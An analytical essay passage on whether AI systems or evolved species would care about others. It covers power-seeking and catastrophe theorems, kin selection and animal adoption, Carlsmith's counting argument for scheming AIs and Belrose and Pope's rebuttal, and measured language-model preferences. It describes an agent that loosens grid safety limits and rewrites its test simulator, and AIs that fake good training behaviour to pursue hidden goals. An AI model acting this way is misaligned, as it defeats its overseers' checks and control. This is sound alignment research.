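Thorstad also criticises the shuffling of rewards in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In one example, the agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room has several states, but shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the rooms contain three states where it could stay. Shutdown then has the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffled versions, so most versions favour avoiding it.

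Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rooms still have three, 97 percent of the shuffled versions favour going to Dreamland. Perhaps most agents would go there, in which case we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or perhaps any sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as a single state, because its states are so alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, just as the number of outcomes was in the miner's valley.

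Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffled values may not resemble those of any agent that could easily have existed. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he robs her, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to be a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, many more of the shuffled versions of him are criminals, but he is no more dangerous than before.

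This is a strong objection to predicting the behavior of agents that learned their values from experience. It doesn't affect the mathematics of random agents, since their values are shuffled by definition.

### A clumsy robot and a capable one

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots. The first moves its joints at random, so it falls over and stays there. The second is superintelligent and maximises a random reward function. It will do everything it can to bring about the highest-reward outcomes, which may look nothing like the world we know. Both robots are useless, but only the second is dangerous, because it is able to achieve its goal.

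A more realistic example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it changed the code at random, almost none of its changes would be accepted. Suppose instead that it is very capable and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits. Then it rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes.

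Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two levels of performance, both measured by what the designer wants. The first is the best that an agent can expect if it knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. The second is what a very capable agent achieves with the best reward function that contains no information about either. They consider cases where the second level is close to zero and the first is much higher, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. They therefore start from cases where maximising a random goal leads to a worthless world, rather than proving that it does, and ask how much a designer would have to tell the agent to prevent this.

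Their answer is a minimum number of bits:

bits needed ≥ *D*/*a*

Here *a* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. *D* measures the gap between the required performance and the performance with a random goal. The designer has to specify the reward function without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, she has to identify roughly a billion safe outcomes before she can expect the agent to be able to reach one.

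In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If a fraction *s* of outcomes is safe and the agent must reach a safe one with probability *t*, then

*D* = *t* log₂(*t*/*s*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*))

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent must reach a safe outcome half the time. *D* is then about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a billion, the designer has to supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. If only one outcome in a billion is safe and *a* stays the same, *D* is about 14 bits and the minimum is about 1.7 gigabytes.

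Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. For an agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes, each of which might take terabytes. But describing one outcome in full takes more information than narrowing the possibilities down to some safe outcome, which takes few bits unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. For *D* alone to reach a terabyte, with *t* still at one half, the safe fraction would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Whether the designer's task is hopeless therefore depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are, which the theorem takes as given.

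The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that it is bad to flood a village is no evidence that it is bad to burn one down. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group share one value and each group's value is independent of the others. The formula stays the same, except that *a* is now the probability that the agent could reach a given group. They argue that this probability may be as small as before, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all be unattainable. But if even one broad group, such as outcomes in which everyone is left alone, is almost always attainable, *a* is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about *D*.

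Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that produce them. It doesn't cover an agent that imitates human actions, or one whose designer keeps correcting its objective. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer supplies, some objective would let an agent with suitably limited capabilities do better than an agent that knows nothing. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

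Developers often train an AI system for a while and then stop changing it. Such a system may not be maximising anything, so the theorem gives no probability that it would cause a catastrophe.

### Values that are almost right

Even an agent whose values are very close to human values can cause disaster. Cross and colleagues study an agent whose training guarantees that it disagrees with humans about the value of at most a fraction β of all possible states of the world. They call its value function catastrophic if the world ends up as bad as possible by human standards when the agent's power to optimise grows without limit.

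In one railway example, two trains are approaching a junction, and an agent controls a switch for each. Humans want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn slows a train, and if both turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

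The agent is right about three of the four states, but it values the crash most. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans give no state a perfect value of 1, a catastrophic value function can pass the test whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states, which here is 1/4. Any stricter test would require the agent to agree with humans about every state. With ten switches there are 1,024 states, and an error about one of them could be enough to make the value function catastrophic.

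If humans consider some states perfect, a catastrophic agent has to be wrong about more states. It must undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a terrible one, so the threshold becomes the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. This holds if humans assign at least three different values. For example, if going straight had a human value of 1, a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about at least two of the four states.

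How much damage the agent does depends on how strongly it optimises. One rule that Cross and colleagues consider multiplies each state's starting probability by *e*^(*k* × value), where *k* represents the agent's power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If all four states start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25 percent when *k* is 0, 31 percent when *k* is 1, 70 percent when *k* is 10 and over 99 percent when *k* is 50.

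This shows that a dangerous error is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. Suppose training gets exactly one of the four states wrong, with each state equally likely to be the wrong one, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the crash only if the error affects the crash state and the new value is above 0.9, which has a one in 40 chance of happening.

The odds can be much worse in a larger world. With 20 switches there are about a million states. Suppose humans value the best one at 0.9, and training gives a random 1 percent of the states random values between 0 and 1. About 1,000 of these 10,000 errors will be above 0.9, so the agent's favourite state is practically certain to be one of them. By human standards, that state is no better than one picked at random, even though the agent values 99 percent of states correctly. This is another case of extremal Goodhart,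 but it depends on errors being scattered at random, and a system that learns values from examples will probably make similar errors about similar states.

Cross and colleagues also consider a world that can vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. There, a catastrophic value function can pass any such test, however strict. For example, adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst possible state gives an agent that likes this state best but almost never disagrees with humans. Cross and colleagues admit such a function isn't particularly natural, and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity.

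A more ordinary error is to care about the right things in the wrong proportions, as Cross and colleagues' restaurant agent does. Suppose humans value *a* twice as much as *b*, the agent values *b* twice as much as *a*, and there are resources for ten units in total. Humans would choose ten units of *a*, worth 20 to them. The agent chooses ten units of *b*, worth 10 to humans, which is half of what they could have had but much better than getting neither. Call a state efficient if nobody could get more of one good thing without giving up some of another. Cross and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind will at worst pick the efficient state humans like least, and how bad that is for humans depends on which states are possible.

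Calculating a probability of catastrophe from any of these results would require knowing which errors training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest starting with a simplicity prior, but some fact about training would first have to determine which machine to use for measuring simplicity.

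## What evolution shows about how concern arises

Real agents get their values from some process rather than a random draw, and the process with the longest record is evolution. Animals mostly want things that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so their values come from a small and unusual part of the space of possible values. The question is how often values in that part include concern for others.

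Evolution can produce concern for other beings even though, as Heylighen (2026) writes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, natural selection promotes selfishness. At the most basic level, an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring, and it sees others first of all as rivals. But offspring are other beings, and selection can favour helping more distant ones too.

### Helping relatives and partners

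A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. Biologists call this *kin selection*. William Hamilton worked out the condition for it in 1964:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through recent common ancestry. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an animal has one fewer offspring because it helps, and the recipient raises three more. The gene for helping spreads if the recipient is a full sibling, because *rb* is 1.5 and so greater than *c*, but it dies out if the recipient is a first cousin, because *rb* is only 0.375.

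Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, tested the rule on a small songbird in a Sheffield valley. All the birds try to breed in spring, but predators destroy most nests. When a pair loses its nest too late in the season to start again, one of the two, usually the male, may help feed another pair's chicks. Researchers have ringed nearly every adult in the valley since 1994, and they use DNA to measure how closely the helpers are related to the chicks.

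Each extra helper raises a male fledgling's chance of joining the local breeding population the next year by about 6.2 percentage points. (The study counts only males because most females leave the valley.) An average brood has 8.9 fledglings, 53 percent of them male, so a helper adds 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062, or about 0.29 male recruits. The average relatedness between helper and chick is only 0.16, so the benefit weighted by relatedness, *rb*, is about 0.047. A helper's relatedness to chicks in its own brood would average about 0.48, slightly less than half because a few chicks have a different father. The helper therefore gains as long as helping loses it fewer than about 0.1 male recruits of its own (0.047 / 0.48). Hatchwell and his colleagues found that helping lowers a helper's chance of survival, but that the benefits outweigh this loss.

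Kin selection doesn't favour helping strangers, because their relatedness *r* is zero. Reciprocity can favour helping them if they are likely to return the help. Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and each animal stops helping a partner who doesn't help back. An animal that takes help once and gives none gains 3, while one that keeps helping gains 2 per meeting. If there is a 50 percent chance of another meeting each time, the partners meet twice on average and helping yields 4, which is more than 3, so selection favours it. If the chance is 20 percent, they meet 1.25 times on average and helping yields only 2.5, so selection doesn't favour it. In general, the chance of another meeting must exceed *c*/*b*, the helper's loss divided by the partner's gain.

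An article in Scientific American describes a related "logic of interdependence", in which group members who depend on one another for survival each have an interest in keeping the others well. None of this favours helping anyone too weak to be useful, which is the kind of help Christiano and Soares were arguing about.

### Why an animal would care instead of calculating

These rules explain why a behaviour such as feeding a nephew spreads, but not what motivates it. A bird could feed its nephew by reflex, without wanting anything for him, and a clever enough animal could do it for a calculated benefit. Selection cannot directly favour one of these motives over another if both lead to the same behaviour.

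In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a chatroom conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky explains why evolution often produces wants instead of calculations. Our ancestors didn't know what led to more descendants. A mutation that makes an animal dislike rotten food is much more likely to arise than one that makes it both want descendants and know that rotten food reduces their number. Similarly, a fruit bat isn't clever enough to make good use of a rule like "cooperate unless you can get away with cheating".

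Yudkowsky adds that the human genome has little room for detailed instructions. It holds about 750 megabytes. If 90 percent of that is junk and a tenth of the rest controls how the brain is wired, only 7.5 megabytes are left for everything innate in a brain with 100 trillion connections. New abilities therefore have to reuse old parts. Our ancestors needed to predict what other people would do, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models. Once they could do that, a small change was enough to make them feel something of what they imagined another person feeling, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his own foot.

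If this is right, the resulting concern is intrinsic in the sense used here. Evolution explains the wince, but the person who winces isn't trying to have more descendants.

Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* points out that kindness was only one way to form alliances. People also form them through a reputation for honesty, and other minds might do it by being easy for their partners to read, or by merging with them completely. Soares mentions some evidence on the other side. People who don't care about others have not taken over the human population, and humans are good at spotting them. This suggests that real concern was reasonably advantageous among our ancestors, though it doesn't show that it would be among creatures who could read one another's minds.

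### How far care extends in animals

Animals act on wants and cues, so they can end up caring for animals other than those they usually help. Long-tailed tits recognise relatives by calls they learn while growing up. When researchers gave failed breeders a choice between nests of relatives and nests of strangers, the birds strongly preferred the relatives' nests. Even so, Hatchwell and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of helpers in the valley they studied feed chicks they aren't related to.

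Adoption is a stricter test, because raising an orphan takes a lot of effort. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, found five adoptions among 2,230 litters over 19 years. In all five, the adopter was related to the orphan and *rb* exceeded *c*. No orphans without relatives nearby were adopted.

Kangaroos are less careful than squirrels about which young they adopt. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, a six-year study of wild kangaroos, found an adoption rate of 3 percent, more than ten times the rate in the squirrels. The adoptive mothers weren't closely related to the young or to their mothers, and adoption didn't improve the young's chances of survival. The study concludes that the adoptive mothers were probably bad at recognising their own offspring. Similarly, *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* suggests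 that adoption may be a by-product of normal parental care, if an infant in dire need triggers the same hormones and behaviour whoever its mother was.

Adoption among chimpanzees is harder to explain. *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* draws on 27 years of observations of three communities in the Taï forest, where 36 young chimpanzees survived for a time after losing their mothers. An adult counted as an adopter if it treated an orphan as a mother would for at least two months, by staying with it, waiting for it during travel, defending it and sharing food. The study calls this altruistic because the adopter took on a burden and got no visible benefit. Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues (2014), in *‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees*, added observations from Uganda and reanalysed data from other sites. They highlighted adoption by the orphan's siblings, which kin selection can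 explain. They also suggested that a chimpanzee may adopt an unrelated orphan if the two got on well before the mother died.

The same observations are evidence of indifference. Adult chimpanzees at Taï, other than mothers and adopters, don't wait for infants or react when one whimpers at being left behind, and orphans under five normally die. Selection can also favour killing. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs his predecessor fathered, and their mothers can then have his cubs sooner. Heylighen traces human wars, coups and poisonings to a drive for dominance that evolved through competition for resources.

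Care for relatives has evolved many times. For example, birds and mammals independently evolved to feed their young. One reader of Soares's essay "Niceness is unnatural" objected to the title because niceness occurs "often and reliably in nature". This is true of niceness to relatives and companions, but concern for any weak creature an animal happens to meet is much harder to find outside our own species.

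### Whether knowledge and values can vary separately

Heylighen objects more generally to treating values as a free choice from all possible ones. According to Heylighen, intelligence and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth. A bat's echolocation picks out insects to approach and obstacles to avoid, rather than giving the bat a neutral map of its surroundings. Pain, taste and fear similarly rule out some actions before they can kill the animal.

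Heylighen argues that any real intelligence needs values of this kind to determine what to ignore. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on an average turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers many more possibilities, so an agent that first built a complete, value-free model and then worked out the utility of every course of action would never act. Heylighen concludes that the paperclip maximiser is unrealistic.

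The argument is a good reason not to assume that the values of evolved animals are a random draw. An animal that can detect insects in the dark very probably wants to eat insects. But Bostrom's thesis is about which agents can exist, and a correlation between abilities and values in living things doesn't rule out exceptions. An agent also doesn't need values like ours to narrow its options. A good chess player ignores most moves because she has learned which ones tend to win, and someone who wanted to lose could learn to rule out moves in the same way.

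A link between knowledge and values doesn't make concern for others more common either. Evolved animals share an interest in survival and reproduction, and a leopard's knowledge of antelopes is as closely tied to its values as a mother's knowledge of her baby is to hers. Heylighen's picture does help Christiano in another way. Christiano's argument relies on minds being messy, and in Heylighen's picture an animal has many partly independent mechanisms, which evolved at different times and are used to evaluate different things, rather than a single utility function.

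### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky thinks that human kindness depended on a long series of accidents. Some are in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of his and Soares's supplement, and others are in a summary by Christiano:

- Our ancestors lived by trading favours and needed allies.
- They weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, so they evolved feelings that did the job roughly.
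- The people around them were mostly allies or relatives, so general goodwill usually went to the right people.
- They understood others by using their own brains as models, which led to empathy.
- Some cultures adopted religions that taught that everyone mattered, or came to believe in moral truths.
- Natural selection had little time to remove kindness after humans became clever enough to do without it.

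Other species could have turned out differently at each point. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might instinctively know that one individual shares 50 percent of their genes and another 12.5 percent, and never develop a general warmth that could extend to anyone. Aliens as closely related as ants in a colony might never need to make friends with outsiders.

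They also think culture mattered a great deal. They believe that the idea that God made all people equal played an important part in ending most slavery, and that nobody knows whether a society can keep caring about everyone for centuries without such a belief. They accept that there must be other routes to universal kindness, but they would be "only saddened, not shocked" to learn that, say, just 1 percent of alien species cared about beings like us. They think an AI that developed by solving artificial problems and predicting human text would be much less likely to care.

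Christiano finds the list unconvincing. Nobody has shown that these conditions are unusually favourable to kindness, and each seems to be a separate influence that makes a species somewhat kinder, rather than part of one delicate mechanism. If it is easy to think of ten influences that made humans kinder, other species probably have influences of their own, and the more influences there are, the more they should average out.

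How common kindness is among species depends heavily on how many influences it requires. Suppose there are ten possible influences, each with an independent 20 percent chance of occurring in a species. If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, 89 percent of species will have some, but if all ten are necessary, only about one species in 10 million will. Christiano thinks the truth is closer to the first case, while Yudkowsky's talk of contingencies suggests something closer to the second.

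Extremes are also rare when many influences add up. If each of the ten influences instead has a 50 percent chance of being present in a species, 89 percent of species will have between three and seven of them, and only one in 1,024 will have none. With a single influence, half of all species would have none. So a longer list of additive causes gives less reason to think humans are exceptional. Christiano admits that anyone explaining human kindness will pick the influences that were strongest in humans, so those influences may be weaker in other species.

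Which case applies probably depends on how much concern is required. Soares lists some details of human kindness, including how far to adopt another's goals, how long to be patient and how to guard against cheats. An alien mind that settled them all differently might not seem kind to us. But a faint reluctance to wipe out a harmless species doesn't need all these details, and several of the influences on the list could each produce it alone.

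Soares also doubts that such concern would survive reflection. A mind might notice that it is kind only to people it can see. Humans who notice this in themselves sometimes respond by giving to strangers abroad, but another mind might resolve the inconsistency by dropping kindness altogether. A commenter replied that an agent that already values altruism, and endorses valuing it, would try to avoid dropping it. That protects concern once it is well established, but may not before then.

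### One kind species as evidence

Christiano thinks the human case is strong evidence that other minds would have some kindness. He believes humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on weak creatures, so it would be striking if other minds were a million times less kind. We have not observed an intelligent species that lacks kindness, and he considers the single observation of humans stronger evidence than armchair arguments that kindness must be rare.

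He also denies that human kindness is just a mistake, like a kangaroo caring for the wrong joey, because humans can tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and still care a little about all of them. This is a fair point, but a feeling that evolved for relatives could extend to strangers without anyone confusing the two.

Human kindness would be weak evidence about other minds if we ask about kindness only because we have it. That would be the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, which is choosing the target after seeing where the shot landed. For example, humans liking ice cream is a poor reason to expect aliens to like it, since we would never have asked about ice cream if we hadn't invented it. Christiano replies that we didn't choose the question about kindness to suit our own peculiarities, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI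 would be kind to it or kill it.

This answers the worry for a broad question, such as whether an agent would use any resources at all to help weak creatures. It works less well for the specifically human way of caring. Soares thinks we may have picked that standard to fit our own habits, since another species might find some other way of treating the weak just as reasonable.

Even if we didn't pick the trait because we have it, how much we can learn from a single case depends on what we believed beforehand. For example, two people might both start with the 1 percent that Yudkowsky and Soares mention as their best estimate of the share of evolved intelligent species that are kind, but disagree about how uncertain that estimate is.

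Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a share, such as the share of species that are kind, with a *Beta distribution*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are its two parameters. If one randomly chosen species turns out to be kind, the average rises to (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

| Prior | Average before | Chance that the share is below one in a million | Chance that the share is above half | Average after one kind species |
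|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | About 87% | About 0.7% | 50.5% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | About 0.01% | Practically zero | 2.0% |

The first person thinks some unknown fact about minds probably makes kindness almost nonexistent, but might make it common. Finding one kind species is strong evidence against kindness being almost nonexistent, because such a species would then be extremely unlikely. The second person is nearly sure that kindness occurs in a few percent of cases at most. On that view a kind species is only somewhat unlikely, so one example hardly changes the second person's estimate.

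In general, the average rises by the variance divided by the old average, where the variance measures how widely the prior is spread. The variance is about 0.005 for the first prior and about 0.0001 for the second, so the first person's estimate rises by about 49.5 percentage points and the second's by about 1.

Christiano reasons more like the first person. He says he has no idea under what conditions evolved life would be kind, and asks how anyone could have a prior narrow enough for confident predictions. Defending the second prior requires knowing enough about how minds evolve to be nearly sure that kindness is never common. Yudkowsky's list of accidents isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show how often similar accidents happen elsewhere. But the first prior is also a choice, and nobody has derived its extreme shape from biology.

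The same calculation applies to any human trait, including cruelty. Humans keep billions of animals in miserable conditions and have often massacred one another. So the single case of humans is evidence that a little concern, on the weight reading, is common among evolved minds. It is equally good evidence that such minds often do terrible things to the weak when they gain by it. On the refusal reading, humans as a species would count as a case without concern.

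The calculation also assumes that we are a random example of an evolved intelligent species, but the sample includes only species that can ask the question. Suppose a species needs some kindness to cooperate on a large scale, and so to build a civilisation that can ask it. Then every species that asks will find that it is kind, however rare kindness is among evolved intelligent species. If there are enough species that a few kind ones would exist even if kindness were rare, our kindness is no evidence about the overall share, and both estimates stay at 1 percent.

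If the selection effect is weaker, with kind species ten times as likely as others to reach the point of asking, the first person's estimate rises to about 33 percent instead of 50.5, and the second's to just under 2 percent.

In either case, concern for others would be more common among species that build civilisations than among species overall, and in the extreme case every civilisation-building species would have it. This wouldn't apply to minds that people build, since such minds can become powerful without first evolving to cooperate with one another.

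## What training shows about the values of AI systems

AI systems get their values from training. A developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction improves the network's score. For a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the score at first measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, and later how well its answers meet the developer's standards.

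A network's training score depends only on what it does, and many different values could produce the same behavior. Some people who worry about AI conclude that training will probably produce values nobody intended, because the intended values are a tiny fraction of those that could earn a high score. This is another counting argument, but we can test this one against what training produces.

### Counting the goals that score well

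Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out an argument about *schemers*, AIs that do well in training so that they can gain power later for some long-term goal. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that wants gold coins will score well, and so will one that only wants the reward. But an AI that wants as many staples as possible, for all time, could score just as well if it understood that it was being trained. It would collect coins to keep training from changing its goal, and wait for a chance to make staples.

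The strict version of the argument has four steps:

1. To score well without scheming, an AI needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we know of some reason why training would avoid them. He admits that this reasoning is not especially principled. He worries about the strict version because training might favour one kind of AI even if that kind can have only a few goals, just as someone who prefers Mexican food will eat it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

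Neither version is directly about concern for others. Carlsmith lists happiness among the things a schemer might want, and a schemer that wanted everyone to be happy would care about others. But if almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, a schemer's goal is close to a random draw, and strong concern for people was rare under most of the distributions considered earlier.

Both versions also assume that scheming would protect an AI's goal during training, which Carlsmith doubts. Schemers with different goals all collect coins in the same way, so a high score doesn't stop the goal from changing as training adjusts the weights. He compares a schemer to someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering her brain to make her stack better. By the end, she might want to give to very different charities, or have become obsessed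 with bricks.

### Networks that could have memorised their answers

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, so it fails on new examples. Far more possible networks overfit than succeed on new examples, because success requires quite specific outputs on those examples, while a network that overfits can give almost any. By the logic of the strict argument, training should therefore produce a network that overfits.

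Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for a network trained on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right. One of them picked at random would get only about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 problems right, by luck. Trained networks do much better than that on problems they haven't seen.

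Trained neural networks can do well on new examples even though networks that do badly on them also exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many had weights close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right. Wider networks can represent more functions that generalise badly than narrow ones can, yet they usually generalise better.

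In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible arrangements work. Training, like natural selection, doesn't choose at random from all the possibilities. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

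Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about how training works could reasonably have expected overfitting, as many researchers did before they had tried very large networks. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that he ate out on Saturday. It seems quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Now we learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his hobbies, but that is hardly a reason to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food.

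Networks' ability to generalise would be evidence against scheming if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also made it avoid schemers. Carlsmith hasn't seen a good argument that it does. An overfitted network is easy to catch because it gives wrong answers to new addition problems, which a schemer would answer correctly.

The parody refutes the last step of the strict argument, because the fact that one kind of model is more numerous doesn't imply that training is more likely to produce it. But the parody doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 percent, which would require evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope suggest some. For example, they suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it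 could now escape.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay proposed counting settings of the weights instead of functions, which gives the right answer about overfitting. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions get a larger share under this count. Suppose a network has 100 weights that can each be 0 or 1. If a simple function fixes only 30 of them, the other 70 can take either value, so 2^70 settings produce it. If a complicated function fixes 90, only 2^10 settings produce it, so the simple function is about a billion billion times as common. Addition is far simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting settings favours networks that learn to add.

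Counting settings thus works much like a simplicity prior, and the dispute is then about which goals are simple. One reader argued that counting still favours schemers, because a program containing "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one containing only "the goal is" and using whatever happens to be next in the computer's memory as the goal. If an AI can score well with any goal at all, the shorter program does as well as the longer one and usually has a goal nobody wanted.

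Another reader answered with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI on video game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. The AI learned to run right instead of learning to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, it learned to get the coin. An astronomical number of stranger goals would also have fitted those levels, but they were more complicated. This is good evidence that training can select the intended goal when other goals lead to a lower score. But this AI was much too simple to scheme, and a scheming AI's goal would not lower its score.

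*Scheming AIs* estimates how much space a network could save by having a simpler goal. If a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes up at most a millionth of the network. A schemer saves even less, because it has to understand what the developer rewards in order to score well. It saves only on how its motives refer to a concept it already has. Even if the network had 2^50 concepts, or about a quadrillion, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any of them.

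A trained language model already has the concepts of a person and a want, so simplicity alone gives little reason to expect concern for others to be rare among these networks. Simplicity doesn't make concern likely either.

Even people who defend counting arguments may think the odds depend mostly on training. In *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, the online debate about random networks with a quadrillion layers, the defender guessed that such a network, if superintelligent, would have a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. The guess rose to about 20 percent for one that had first learned to predict human text, and to perhaps 50 percent after further training. The defender called these the first numbers that came to mind, but if they are even roughly right, the original count has almost no bearing on the final estimate.

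### Whether a network has a goal apart from what it does

Belrose and Pope also object to the argument's apparent assumption that an AI's goal is a separate part, which could be changed from coins to staples while everything else stayed the same. They call this view *goal realism*. If it were right, the goal would explain the AI's behaviour, and Huemer's version of the principle of indifference might permit equal probabilities for different goals. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that a network learns a collection of habits for different situations, and that its "goal" is our way of summarising those habits.

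One of their reasons is that a separate slot for goals would be wasteful. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that was useless for its present one, whereas a network that specialises in one task can drop it. They also argue that even a system with an explicit goal inside it might not pursue that goal in any general way. For example, hospital software might have a language model write many plans for an operation, then pick the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given vastly more plans to choose from, the software would probably pick one that exploited a quirk of the ratings, such as a plan in which the staff cleaned the operating room constantly and never operated. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

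The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is after flies or little black dots. In the frog's pond, both goals lead to the same snaps. Belrose and Pope don't think there has to be a precise answer. In their view, if the frog behaves the right way in every situation it is likely to encounter, it is aiming at the right thing for all practical purposes.

This account works for frogs that stay in their ponds, but an AI may face situations very different from those in its training. Like Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates pi, it might treat people well only while doing so served its goal. A reductionist can accept that this differs from real concern. Belrose and Pope themselves say that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation, but training may never include that situation.

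Carlsmith adds that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. For example, he books a flight to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that the flight will get him there. An AI that plans this deliberately has goals in a fairly full sense, whatever its weights look like.

### The preferences that language models state

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the options reversed, because a model's answer may depend on which comes first.

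They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ turns any number into a probability and gives one half for zero. For example, if *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time.

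The more capable a model was, the better such utilities fitted its answers. For the largest models, the probability of circular preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*) was below 1 percent. Larger models were also more likely to follow their utilities when they could answer freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

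To compare the value of different lives, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's utility for *N* units of something:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose the utility of *N* lives in a country is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the second, one life in the second is worth ten in the first, because ln(10) is about 2.3. In the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. GPT-4o's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs was worth more than that of certain people.

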